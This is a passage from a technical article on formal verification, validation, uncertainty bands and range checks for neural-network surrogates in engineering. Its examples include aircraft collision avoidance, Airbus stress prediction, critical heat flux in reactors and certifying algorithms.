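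Splitting the inputs into two cases solves the problem. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second unit gives 0 and *y* is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, the first unit gives 0 and *y* is *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic can prove the limit of 1.5 only after this split.

A unit is undecided if the input *z* to max(0, *z*) could be either positive or negative. Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so *k* of them can require up to 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a billion for thirty units. Often many of these cases are impossible. In the example, two undecided units give four combinations, but the units can never both be active, and they are both inactive only when *x*₁ equals *x*₂.

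Tighter bounds can make some splits unnecessary. If *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between −1 and 1, then max(0, *z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2 and max(0, −*z*) is at most (1 − *z*)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels *z* and gives an upper bound of exactly 1 on *y*, without any splitting. CROWN, a widely used method, uses straight-line bounds like these. It is quick, but in a deep network the gaps between the bounds and the true outputs can add up until the final bound is too loose to prove the property. Such a method is called "incomplete" because it may prove the property or reach no conclusion. A "complete" method keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, which can take a very long time.

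### ACAS Xu

Much of the early work on verifying networks concerned ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations in advance and stored it in a table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that even a heavily reduced version of the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small networks to imitate the table, much as engineers train a surrogate to imitate a solver.

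In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) pointed out that simulations can cover only a finite number of encounters. They proposed bounding the networks' outputs with the verification tools Reluplex and ReluVal, then working out every way an encounter could end. With this method, they could prove that networks for simplified systems were safe as long as the aircraft's movements stayed within assumed limits.

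Reluplex was the first tool of its type designed for deep networks, and researchers used it to check ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe how these checks became a standard problem set. Four of the properties are checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of just under two minutes for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a violation in the other 47. All three ran on graphics processors, so faster hardware probably accounts for some of the improvement.

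### Airbus's stress surrogates

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to an engineering surrogate. Airbus wants to plan maintenance from the loads each aircraft has experienced, instead of assuming the worst case for the whole fleet. Its structural simulations are too slow for this, so it is developing networks that predict 81 stresses from 216 loads. The research prototypes in the study had two hidden layers of 165 units each.

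The researchers tested whether small changes in the loads could cause large changes in the predicted stresses. Starting from a test point, they allowed every load to vary by up to 5%. The limit on the resulting change was 5% for predicted stresses above 10 in the network's scaled units and 1 unit for smaller stresses. The network was stable at that point only if all 81 stresses stayed within their limits.

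Airbus had previously checked stability by sampling random changes, which was slow and incomplete. The new procedure has three steps. An attack program first searches for a change in the loads that breaks a limit. CROWN then tries to prove stability at the points where the attack failed. Whatever remains goes to an exact solver, which represents each undecided unit with a yes-or-no variable. The results for 1,000 test points and two networks, one trained with 2 passes through the data and one with 500, were:

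| | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Attack found a violation | 442 | 448 |
| CROWN proved stability | 554 | 529 |
| Exact solver proved stability | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three steps | 16.6 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Time with the exact solver alone | 267 seconds | 1,091 seconds |

The procedure reached a definite result for every point. In theory, 330 units could require checking about 10⁹⁹ cases, but when the loads vary by only 5%, the bounds determine most of the units without splitting them into cases. Longer training made the proofs slower without making the network more stable.

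The 44% failure rate is harder to interpret, because even a perfectly accurate surrogate could fail this test. Suppose one load adds 60 units of stress at some point and another takes away 40, leaving 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 63 − 38 = 25, a rise of 25% when the property allows only 5%. With 216 loads, such cancellation is probably common. The allowed change also drops abruptly, from 1 unit at a stress of 10 to about 0.5 at a stress of 10.1, which may help explain why most violations involved stresses above 10.

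Ducoffe and colleagues do not report how the original simulation responds to the same changes in load. That comparison would show whether the network is too sensitive or the property is too strict. They suggest studying looser limits. The proofs also cover only small regions around 1,000 points, so the network could still behave erratically between those regions.

### The size and reliability of the tools

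In the competition's main track, 13 tools attempted up to 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and solved 3,164, or 94%. Ladner and colleagues also included a deliberately simple tool that runs an attack and then computes bounds without any splitting. It solved 46%, which means many of the problems are no longer difficult.

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. One network in the competition has 138 million weights, but some of its problems involve changing a single pixel in an image. The number of undecided units matters more, and it grows as the range of inputs widens. In a set of 60 problems about much smaller image classifiers, the winner solved 38. The organisers had chosen many of these for their difficulty, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. An engineer who wants a proof for every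 bracket from 4 to 10 millimetres thick needs it to cover a far wider range than 5% around one design, so the success rate in the Airbus study may not apply.

Many of the competition's problems concern whether small changes to an image or a sentence could alter its classification, but some are closer to engineering. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. Some properties require the estimate to stay within a given range, and others require it to move in the expected direction when an input changes (monotonicity). Seven tools solved all 62 of these problems.

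Formal verification tools can give wrong answers because their code can have bugs. Ducoffe and colleagues describe formal methods as unable to give a wrong answer, but that is true only of the mathematics. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Another tool gave 955, which its developer attributed partly to a late bug in the code that reports counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

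Anyone can check a claim that a network violates a property by running the network on the supposed counterexample. A wrong proof that the property holds is harder to catch and more dangerous. The organisers now include problems with known answers, some with counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. In the longer term, they want tools to produce proofs that others can check. Until then, a firm that uses a proof to justify skipping other checks should treat the verification tool itself as needing qualification. Running a second, independently written tool would be a sensible precaution.

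Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits. If the proven maximum is 249.9999 megapascals and the limit is 250, rounding could push the network's output over the limit. The same network can give slightly different results on another processor or software version. Engineers can allow for these errors and differences by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need. The proof has to cover the implemented version of the network as well.

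### The missing specification

A surrogate can satisfy every property discussed so far and still be useless. For example, a surrogate that predicts a stress of 100 megapascals for every bracket under every load is perfectly stable, stays within any reasonable output range, and never predicts a lower stress when the load rises. Verification tools would prove all of this almost instantly. Proving these properties can rule out some kinds of bad behaviour, but it doesn't show that the predictions are accurate.

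The full specification for a surrogate is that it agrees with the solver it imitates, within a stated error, for every design in its range. To prove this, a tool would have to compare the network with the solver across that range, but the solver is usually a large program that no verification tool can handle. The exceptions tend to be cases where nobody needs a surrogate. For example, if a structure has a fixed shape and responds linearly, each stress is a weighted sum of the loads, which a tool could compare with the network but an engineer could also compute directly.

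Christensen and colleagues studied a rare case in which the full specification is available. They used simplified open versions of the collision-avoidance system, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. In each, a table gives the correct advice at every point of a grid, with about 2 million points in the first system and 36 million in the second. They trained networks on the entire table and compared their output with it at every point. The networks matched the table at 99.65% of the points in the first system and 97.77% in the second. A small extra table stores the correct advice for the remaining points, and the program checks it before using the network. This combination, which they call a Safety Net, is correct at every grid point however poor the network is.

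The researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data. This is reasonable here because the table contains every input the networks will ever receive, though it would normally be a serious mistake. The aircraft's actual situation usually falls between grid points, so the program rounds it to the nearest one. The proof does not show that the advice for the nearest point is right for the actual situation.

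A firm could do the same with the bracket surrogate only by running the solver at every grid point. With ten values for each of six inputs and 15 minutes per run, this would take more than 28 years on one computer. The firm could then look up the results in a table, and would need the network only to save memory or to estimate values between grid points.

Physical laws can supply part of the missing specification. One problem set in the competition uses networks that predict how to operate an electricity grid. Each network comes with a second set of calculations that measures how far the prediction violates conditions such as the balance of power at each junction. A verification tool can then look for the worst violation over a range of demands. This tests much more than stability, because a network that gave the same answer for every demand would be stable but would fail. But a prediction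 can satisfy all the listed conditions and still differ from the solver's answer, for example by balancing the power at a higher cost.

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a learned component can reach the very high reliability possible for hand-written software, partly because it lacks a specification. They propose aiming instead for statistical guarantees that limit how often the component will fail in its expected use. Such guarantees may be enough for a surrogate that searches for good designs, but they are less satisfactory for one that decides which load cases an engineer will check.

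### Bounding the error over a whole range

Engineers can sometimes bound a surrogate's error over its whole range without running the solver everywhere. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) shows how to train a network that never gives a lower value than the function it imitates. The method requires the function to be monotonic, meaning that it never falls when any of its inputs rises.

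Suppose the peak stress in a bracket rises with the load, and the solver gives 60, 120, 180 and 240 megapascals at 5, 10, 15 and 20 kilonewtons. The developers build the network so that its output cannot fall as the load rises, for instance by allowing no negative weights. They then train it to return, at each load, at least the solver's value for the next load up, which means at least 60 megapascals at zero load, 120 at 5 kilonewtons, 180 at 10 and 240 at 15.

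These four conditions cover every load in between. At 7 kilonewtons, the network must return at least what it returns at 5, which is at least 120. The solver returns at most what it returns at 10, which is 120. The network therefore cannot underestimate the solver's result. An auditor can check the guarantee by confirming that no weight is negative and running the network at the four loads.

This method makes the network overestimate the stress. If the stress is proportional to the load, the true value at 7 kilonewtons is 84 megapascals, but the network returns at least 120. With steps of 1 kilonewton, it would need to return only 96 or more, but the solver would have to run 20 times instead of four. Gauffriau and colleagues reduce the number of runs by using large steps where the function changes slowly, but they say the number of inputs must still be moderate. They also describe a version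 that uses only existing results, which would suit a firm with an archive of old simulations.

When a quantity is monotonic, this method guarantees that the network does not underestimate the solver's result anywhere in the range, which ordinary testing cannot do. Some engineering quantities are not monotonic. For example, stress can rise and then fall as a hole moves across a bracket, and a second load can reduce the stress caused by the first.

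Engineers can also compare a network directly with the physical equation. For example, a tight cable with tension *T* that sags by *w* under a uniform load *q* obeys *Tw*″ = −*q*, where *w*″ measures how sharply the cable curves. Suppose a network predicts the sag and is built so that the ends do not move. If a verification tool can show that the network's value of *Tw*″ is within 2% of −*q* at every point, then the error in the sag obeys the same equation with a load of at most 2% of *q*. The predicted sag is therefore within 2% of the exact one everywhere along the cable. If the load and tension are also inputs to the network, one proof can cover every cable in a stated range. Engineers can use the same reasoning to bound the error of a single answer, which is much easier than proving something about the whole network.

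The cable is an unusually favourable case, because the relative error in the sag is no larger than the relative error in the equation. In other problems, a small error in the equation can cause a much larger error in the answer. In turbulent flow, for example, small differences grow quickly with time, so a bound that holds for every input may be far too wide to help a designer.

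## Validating a network and fixing the range of its use

A proof that a surrogate stays within 2% of its solver is of little use if the solver is inaccurate for the real structure. Engineers need measurements to find out how far a result is from reality. Measurements are expensive, so they make a limited number and then decide which designs and conditions those measurements support. The nuclear industry has done this for decades with formulas that nobody could derive from theory, and its rules are a good starting point for networks.

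### Comparing a simulation with an experiment

Validation starts with the intended use, which determines which quantity must be accurate and how accurate it must be. Suppose engineers need the highest temperature of a plate that cools a car's battery. The solver predicts 58 °C and a laboratory test gives 62 °C. The prediction is 4 °C below the measurement, but part of that difference may come from the thermometers, the mesh or a slightly wrong value for the coolant flow.

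The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard V&V 20 covers such comparisons in fluid flow and heat transfer. It defines the comparison error as the simulation result minus the measured data, *E* = *S* − *D*, which is −4 degrees here. The engineers then estimate the uncertainty in the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement. If these uncertainties are independent and equal to 1, 2 and 1 degrees, they combine to √(1² + 2² + 1²), or about 2.4 degrees. Doubling this gives roughly 95% confidence, so the error of the model itself probably lies between −8.9 and +0.9 degrees.

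The model's prediction may be 9 degrees too low, so the real temperature could be about 67 °C. The model is therefore good enough for this plate if the battery can tolerate 80 °C, but not if the limit is 65 °C.

A validation result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026), in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, point out that a model can be valid under one set of experimental conditions and invalid under another. They also outline NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B, which covers data traceability, verification, validation, technical review and management. A team has to go through the requirements again after every modification, so the standard mainly suits models behind highly critical decisions. They mainly criticize this standard and four similar approaches for depending largely on what developers report about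 their own work. This is a bigger problem with a network from an outside supplier, because the customer has no readable equations to check instead.

### Critical heat flux

In a pressurised-water reactor, water boils in places along the fuel rods, and the bubbles help carry heat away. If a rod gives off too much heat per unit area, the bubbles crowd together and keep liquid from reaching the surface. The rod's temperature then jumps, and its metal cladding may weaken or melt. The heat flow per unit area at which this happens is called the critical heat flux.

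Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues (2019) write in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a draft guide by NRC staff, that the ultimate cause of critical boiling transition is not fully understood. Engineers therefore raise the power of a test assembly until a sensor shows a sudden temperature rise, usually of 11 to 28 degrees in under a second, and fit a formula to many such tests. Physics may suggest the form of the formula, but the constants come from the data. Kaizer and colleagues conclude that engineers must validate these formulas against experiments and should not use them outside the range of the validation data.

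The safety margin is the predicted critical heat flux at a point divided by the actual heat flux there. If the formulas that predict critical heat flux were perfect, any ratio above 1 would be safe. Because they are imperfect, NRC guidance for these reactors is that there should be a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest rod does not reach the critical condition.

The probability refers to the share of cases that are safe, and the confidence allows for luck in the choice of tests. One simple way to satisfy both is to use 59 independent tests. For each test, the engineers divide the predicted critical heat flux by the measured one, and note the largest ratio, say 1.15. If more than 5% of all cases had a larger ratio, the chance that 59 tests would miss them all would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that a limit of 1.15 on the safety margin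 covers the formula's error in at least 95% of cases. Actual limits may also allow for other uncertainties.

### How the NRC judges a fitted model

Kaizer and colleagues call a model credible if people can trust it for its intended purpose. They treat credibility as yes or no because the decision to use a model is also yes or no. Their framework divides the claim that a model is credible into goals for the experimental data, the model's construction and the measured error. It then ranks the possible evidence for each goal from weakest to strongest, since a model used for a reactor needs stronger evidence than one used for a student's homework.

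Many of the criteria would apply to a network with little change. The assessor identifies the training and validation data, checks how densely the validation data cover the conditions expected in use, and looks for sparse regions. Another criterion concerns regions where the model errs in the dangerous direction, which for critical heat flux means predicting a value that is too high.

The framework also requires analysts to measure error by using the model as people will use it in practice. In one example, an assembly of 25 rods has 1,728 points, each with its own predicted critical heat flux, but the experiment gives only one measured value. Analysts usually compare that value with the prediction at the point with the smallest predicted margin, rather than at the point where the sensor reacted, because nobody analysing a real reactor will know the true location in advance. If engineers use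 a bracket surrogate only for its peak stress, the corresponding test compares the surrogate's highest predicted stress with the solver's highest, wherever each occurs.

The formulas need local conditions, such as the flow between particular rods, that nobody can measure directly. A computer code calculates these conditions, so Kaizer and colleagues require complete revalidation if someone moves a formula to another code or substantially changes the settings.

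In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, Joshua Kaizer, an NRC engineer who chairs ASME's subcommittee on AI and machine learning, proposes a framework for any learned model that predicts a physical value. He argues that most existing frameworks may miss errors nobody has seen before because they depend on experience. His framework starts from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and the assessor decides whether each can reasonably be demonstrated. This approach may reveal gaps in a checklist, but experts still have to judge what counts as a reasonable demonstration.

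Kaizer treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which engineers have knowledge beyond the data. For example, they know that forces must still balance outside the conditions in which a structural solver was tested, so they might cautiously use it slightly beyond those conditions. This reason does not apply to a network fitted to the same tests.

### Networks against the older formulas

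In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models in the CTF Subchannel*, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) compared six networks with three older methods. They trained the networks on an NRC database of about 24,600 tests, all on single heated tubes, and kept 1,216 for the final evaluation. Two networks predict the critical heat flux directly. The other four correct an older method, either the Bowring formula or a 2006 lookup table. Each design has a "local" version, whose inputs are diameter, pressure, flow and steam content, and a version that also uses the heated length.

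The researchers then applied the networks without retraining to 4,863 tests on rod bundles, which are much closer to real fuel. They took the local conditions from the reactor code CTF. They also tested W-3, an older formula made for bundles.

| Method | Median error, tubes | Median error, bundles | Bundle errors above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowring formula | 32.5% | 36.9% | 65% of cases |
| Lookup table | 11.9% | 23.5% | 46% |
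| W-3 formula | Not tested | 24.5% | 49% |
| Network alone, local | 7.6% | 20.2% | 39% |
| Network alone, with length | 5.4% | 18.3% | 32% |
| Network correcting Bowring, local | 7.7% | 28.7% | 57% |
| Network correcting Bowring, with length | 5.5% | 20.6% | 41% |
| Network correcting table, local | 6.9% | 15.5% | 29% |
| Network correcting table, with length | 5.1% | 21.8% | 43% |

Five of the six networks had lower median errors on bundles, the real task, than any of the older methods. But the network that did best on tubes ranked fifth on bundles, where its median error was four times as large as on tubes. A firm that chose by tube score would therefore have picked one of the least accurate networks for bundles.

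The older methods in this comparison are public and fairly general. Reactor vendors fit their own formulas to particular fuel designs (Kaizer and colleagues list dozens), so the results don't show that a network would outperform the formula in a vendor's licence. The Bowring formula may also have been at a disadvantage, since *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that it is valid only for certain ranges of inputs. The bundle errors also include mistakes in CTF's calculated flow. When Furlong and colleagues varied a single mixing coefficient in one bundle, the safety margin at the critical location changed by more than 45%.

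A median error also can't show whether a model meets the NRC's criterion, which depends on the worst overpredictions. All nine methods tended to underpredict on bundles, which is the safe direction. An earlier study, *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025), found that correcting the Bowring formula with a network reduced the spread of its errors, but the corrected formula still tended to overpredict values below 600 kilowatts per square metre. An assessor would have to examine that range separately.

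Blind tests keep developers from choosing a network by its test score. A critical heat flux benchmark from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency used blind tests to measure performance within and beyond the training data. OECD/NEA (2025) reports 47 solutions from 30 institutions.

### Does a surrogate inherit its solver's validation?

Networks for critical heat flux learn from experimental data, but most engineering surrogates learn from a solver's output, and their developers may never compare them with measurements. Some argue that such a comparison is unnecessary if the solver has itself been validated. Wilke (2026), in *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning*, proposes attaching a record of verification and validation to every training example. He argues that a surrogate trained on such data "inherits" a validation envelope.

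The argument needs a further premise, that the surrogate stays close to the solver. Take the battery bracket, whose stress must stay below 250 megapascals. Suppose physical tests show that the solver is within 8% of the measured stress, and the surrogate is within 10% of the solver. If the real stress is 270, the solver may give 248 and the surrogate 224. The surrogate's result seems to leave a margin of 26 megapascals, but the bracket is over the limit. In symbols,

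|*S* − *R*| ≤ |*S* − *M*| + |*M* − *R*|,

where *S* is the surrogate's result, *M* the solver's and *R* the real value. A small total error is guaranteed only if both terms on the right are small.

Good surrogates often differ from their solvers by only 1%. If someone has shown that 1% is the largest difference over the whole range, it is fair to argue for inheritance on the grounds that 1% hardly matters beside 8%. Nobody can establish this from the records attached to the training examples, because they describe the solver's runs, and the surrogate may go wrong at inputs between those runs.

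The solver usually runs fast enough to be compared with the surrogate on hundreds of designs, and the few available physical tests can then establish how far the solver is from reality. Comparing the surrogate directly with physical tests would bound the total error only at those tests, and a firm may have only a dozen. If the solver is 8% low on all of them and the surrogate happens to be 9% above the solver, the two errors nearly cancel and the surrogate appears accurate, but on the next bracket both errors may be in the same direction.

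A surrogate inherits a limit on its range from the solver. If engineers have validated the solver for brackets 3 to 12 millimetres thick and trained the surrogate on brackets of 2 to 10 millimetres, the surrogate's validated range can be at most 3 to 10 millimetres. Wilke's records would help an auditor find that overlap. A network may also be one part of a larger simulation, and Barbedienne and colleagues warn that errors acceptable in each submodel may add up to an unacceptable error in the whole.

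### Setting an error band from held-out cases

Split conformal prediction uses a surrogate's past errors to put a band around its next prediction. The developers train the surrogate on one part of their data and hold out the rest. With 20 held-out brackets, for example, they run both the surrogate and the solver on each and sort the 20 differences by size, ignoring sign. For a target coverage of 90%, they take the 19th smallest. If that is 14 megapascals, the band around a predicted stress of 230 runs from 216 to 244.

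The developers take the 19th smallest of the 20 held-out errors so that the error on the next bracket has at least a 90% chance of being no larger. Adding that unknown error to the list makes 21 errors. If the bracket comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to be in any of the 21 places when they are sorted by size. The chance that it falls in the lowest 19 is 19/21, or 90.5%. Taking the 18th would give only 18/21, or 85.7%, even though 18 is 90% of 20. In general, with *n* held-out errors and an allowed miss rate *α*, the developers take error number (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. For a target of 99%, this would be the 21st of 20 errors, which doesn't exist, so they would need at least 99 held-out errors.

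This works for any network and any distribution of errors, although a poor network gets a wide band. But the held-out and new cases must behave like draws from the same distribution, as Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) note in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*.

Optimisation easily breaks this condition. Suppose the solver gives a stress of 255 megapascals, slightly over the limit, for each of 1,000 candidate brackets, and the surrogate's prediction is within 14 megapascals of that for 900 of them. A program that selects the bracket with the lowest predicted stress will choose the one whose stress the surrogate underestimates most, which is very probably among the 100 outside the band. The guarantee for the full set of candidates does not extend to the selected bracket, so engineers should check that bracket with the solver before relying on it. Conformal intervals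 also failed in the 2026 certificate experiments described in the next section.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only on average across all brackets. Out of 1,000 new brackets, 900 might be thick and 100 thin. If the band contains the solver's result for 850 of the thick ones and 50 of the thin ones, it meets the 90% target while failing on half the thin brackets. The developers can set a separate band for thin brackets, but only if they know that thickness matters and have enough thin examples.

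The average also runs over different possible sets of held-out brackets. With 20 errors, a firm's band has about a 39% chance of containing fewer than 90% of future results, and about a 7% chance of containing fewer than 80%. The NRC's 95% confidence requirement protects against such a shortfall, but an ordinary conformal band does not. With 1,000 held-out errors, any shortfall is likely to be much smaller.

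The error used to set the band must also suit the engineer's decision. If each bracket has 400 load cases and the band covers 90% of them, about 40 cases per bracket will fall outside it. An engineer who needs every load case to be safe should record the largest error for each held-out bracket and set the band from those values.

Finally, the band covers only the difference between the network's prediction and the solver's result. For the bracket with a predicted stress of 230, the solver might give 244. If the solver's result can be 8% below the real stress, the real stress might be 265, which is over the limit.

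### Uncertainty estimates for cars, airfoils and crashes

A conformal band of fixed width gives familiar and unfamiliar designs the same margin. Engineers would prefer an uncertainty estimate that grows when the surrogate is likely to be wrong. Tangsali and colleagues at NVIDIA tested three methods for producing such estimates. They measured the surrogates' errors against solver results, so those errors do not include the difference between the solvers' results and reality.

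A deep ensemble trains five networks from different random starting weights and uses their disagreement as the uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network repeatedly with random parts switched off, 20 times per case for the cars. The last method replaces the network's final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as an input's internal features move away from those in the training data. This method also adds a learned estimate of the error that usually remains.

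For the cars, the researchers trained on 3,252 fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. They tested the surrogates on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (with a separate boot) and 100 estate cars. For the airfoils, they trained on flows at angles between about −2.5 and 12.5 degrees and tested at angles up to about 2.5 degrees beyond either end of that range. The crash data consisted of 150 simulations that varied the thickness of 33 parts of the car's front. The seven simulations used for the final test all lay within the range of the training designs.

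Before correction, bands meant to contain 95% of the solver's values on new fastbacks contained 90% with the Gaussian process, 68% with the ensemble and 51% with dropout. The researchers then rescaled the bands using another 100 fastbacks, which brought all three methods within half a percentage point of the target. On estate cars, the rescaled bands still contained between 91% and 95%. The uncertainty estimates were much less accurate for airfoils outside the training angles, where the Gaussian process's errors were typically 4.7 times as large as its rescaled uncertainty implied, and dropout's errors were typically twice as large as implied.

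Rescaling can't make an uncertainty estimate respond more strongly to a difficult case. In every comparison with unfamiliar cars or angles, the error grew by a larger factor than the uncertainty, or the uncertainty did not grow at all. The figures below show the change for estate cars relative to fastbacks, and for the two worst crash runs relative to the other five.

| Cases and method | Error multiplied by | Uncertainty multiplied by |
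|---|---|---|
| Estate cars, Gaussian process | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| Estate cars, dropout | 1.18 | 1.03 |
| Estate cars, ensemble | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| Worst crash runs, Gaussian process | 3.54 | 1.00 |
| Worst crash runs, dropout | 1.77 | 0.83 |

The crash results are the most worrying. Neither method flagged the two runs with the largest errors, and dropout estimated less uncertainty for them than for the other runs. Someone who checked only the average coverage would still have approved both methods, because their rescaled bands contained 93% and 98% of the values at the points where engineers measure how far the structure pushes into the passenger space. Seven runs are too few to estimate how often large errors go unflagged, but they show that it can happen for designs well inside the training range. A conformal band scaled by these estimates would still be too narrow for those two runs.

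The methods did better at recognising unfamiliar cars, provided the difference was large. For a randomly chosen estate car and fastback, the ensemble gives the estate car the higher uncertainty 88% of the time. For a notchback and a fastback, none of the methods did much better than chance. This failure did little harm here because the pressure error rose by only about 4% to 5% on notchbacks, but a user without solver results would not know that.

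Within a single car, all three methods usually gave higher uncertainty to the parts of the surface with larger errors. An engineer could use this to decide where to look more closely. The uncertainty estimates were less useful for drag, the quantity a designer is likely to care about. The ensemble's estimated uncertainty in drag grew by a factor of 15 to 22 when the calculation allowed for correlation between errors at different points. The link between uncertainty and actual drag error was too inconsistent to rank the methods. Using uncertainty to choose which cars to send back to the solver reduced the remaining pressure error only modestly.

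### Recognising inputs outside the range

A firm can also check the inputs before it runs the surrogate. The simplest check records the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and rejects any input outside that range. It will stop a 2-millimetre bracket if the thinnest in the data was 4 millimetres. But if the firm's thin brackets all carried light loads and its thick ones heavy loads, the check will still pass a 4-millimetre bracket under 20 kilonewtons, because each value occurs in the data, though never together.

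The problem gets worse quickly as the number of inputs grows. If the training data fill the largest ball that fits inside the box, they cover 79% of it with two inputs (a circle in a square), 52% with three, and only 0.25% with ten. Nearly all of the ten-input box is then corners without training data, and the check would accept every point in them.

Furlong and colleagues measured how many of the rod-bundle conditions were covered by the tube data used to train their networks. In about 67% of the conditions, every input was within its range in the tube data. Fewer conditions lay inside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. The share was 49% for the local networks and 36% for those that also used the heated length.

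The hull is stricter than the box, but Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards certification*, a study by Airbus and Spanish universities, that it can contain large regions without data. With many inputs, the hull also takes a great deal of computation to find, and its share of the box shrinks rapidly as the number of inputs grows. The study cites work suggesting that networks regularly operate outside the hull, so being outside is not strong evidence that a prediction is wrong.

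One study checks its test data by measuring how far each test point is from the nearest training example. Its network uses 26 inputs to predict how close parts of an aircraft's fuselage are to six kinds of failure. The study groups the data by location on the fuselage and calculates how far each training point in a group is from its nearest neighbour. A test point is too isolated if its distance to the nearest training point exceeds 97.5% of those values. It is too close if its distance is among the smallest 2.5%, because a near copy of a training example makes the test too easy. The study accepts the split between training and test data if at least 95% of test points fall between these limits.

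Lacasa and colleagues designed the method to judge test data, but a design office could apply the upper limit to each new bracket. This check would wrongly flag about one familiar bracket in 40. The office would also have to choose how to scale the inputs, since 1 millimetre of thickness may matter far more than 1 kilonewton of load.

Distance measures unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to error. For the local networks, the typical rod-bundle condition was 29 times as far from the nearest tube test as the tube tests were from each other, but most of those networks were still more accurate than the older methods. The two bad crash runs, by contrast, involved designs that were not unusual.

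No check on the inputs can detect a relevant difference that the inputs leave out. If a firm trained its surrogate on one aluminium alloy and the alloy is not an input, a bracket in a weaker alloy has the same inputs as an identical bracket in the original alloy. The meaning of an input can also change. In the tube tests, the diameter was that of the tube, but for a bundle CTF calculates an equivalent diameter from the space between the rods. The network takes both as the same input, although they describe different shapes.

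The written range for the bracket surrogate should therefore include the bracket type and solver settings, as well as the alloy, thickness and load limits already in its requirements. It should list combinations the firm has not tested, and the program should apply a distance limit to catch others. When a design fails one of these checks, the engineer can run the solver instead, provided the solver's own validation covers that design.

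## Checking each answer instead of the tool

Tests, proofs and range checks give an engineer reasons to expect that a tool's next answer will be accurate. For some problems, the engineer can instead check the answer itself, without knowing anything about the tool. In an example from Mehlhorn's slides *Certifying Algorithms*, Mathematica 4.2 was asked for the smallest *x* that equals both 1 and 2, and it returned 2. Substituting 2 into the first condition, *x* = 1, shows that this is wrong.

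### Certifying algorithms

Most answers are harder to check, so the program has to supply evidence that they are correct. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2011) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns a certificate with each answer, an easily verified proof that no bug has made that particular answer wrong. A small separate program, the checker, reads the question, the answer and the certificate, and accepts or rejects the answer.

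*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses the greatest common divisor as an example. Suppose a program reports that the largest whole number dividing both 252 and 198 is 18. The user can quickly confirm that 18 divides both, but this doesn't rule out a larger common divisor. The program therefore also returns 4 and −5, which satisfy 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left side of this equation, so it must also divide 18 and can't be larger than 18. This check is valid however the program found 4 and −5.

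Mehlhorn and his colleagues adopted the idea after finding bugs in LEDA, their software library for problems about networks of points and lines. One LEDA program tested whether a network could be drawn on paper without lines crossing. It wrongly answered no for some networks, and nobody noticed until after years of intensive use, according to MPI for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*. The new version outputs a layout without crossings when it answers yes, and a part of the network that makes a crossing unavoidable when it answers no.

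Mehlhorn points out that users need to understand only the certificate and the checker, so a company could keep its program secret and publish the checker. This would suit closed engineering packages, and neural networks even more, since publishing their weights explains little. In slides from a computational design laboratory at MIT, ACDL (2005) similarly proposed that each solution from an engineering code come with error bounds and a certificate that anyone could verify without access to the code.

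The checker itself has to be correct. LEDA's developers had argued that their checkers were so simple that their correctness was evident (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, 2019). One of these checkers examines the output of a program that selects as many lines as possible from a network without using any point twice. Researchers trying to prove this checker correct found that it never confirmed that the selected lines belonged to the network. The checker fits on about a page, so they could fix it and prove it correct. They estimated that proving the program itself, which has 330 lines of code, would take several person-years.

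### A circuit worked by hand

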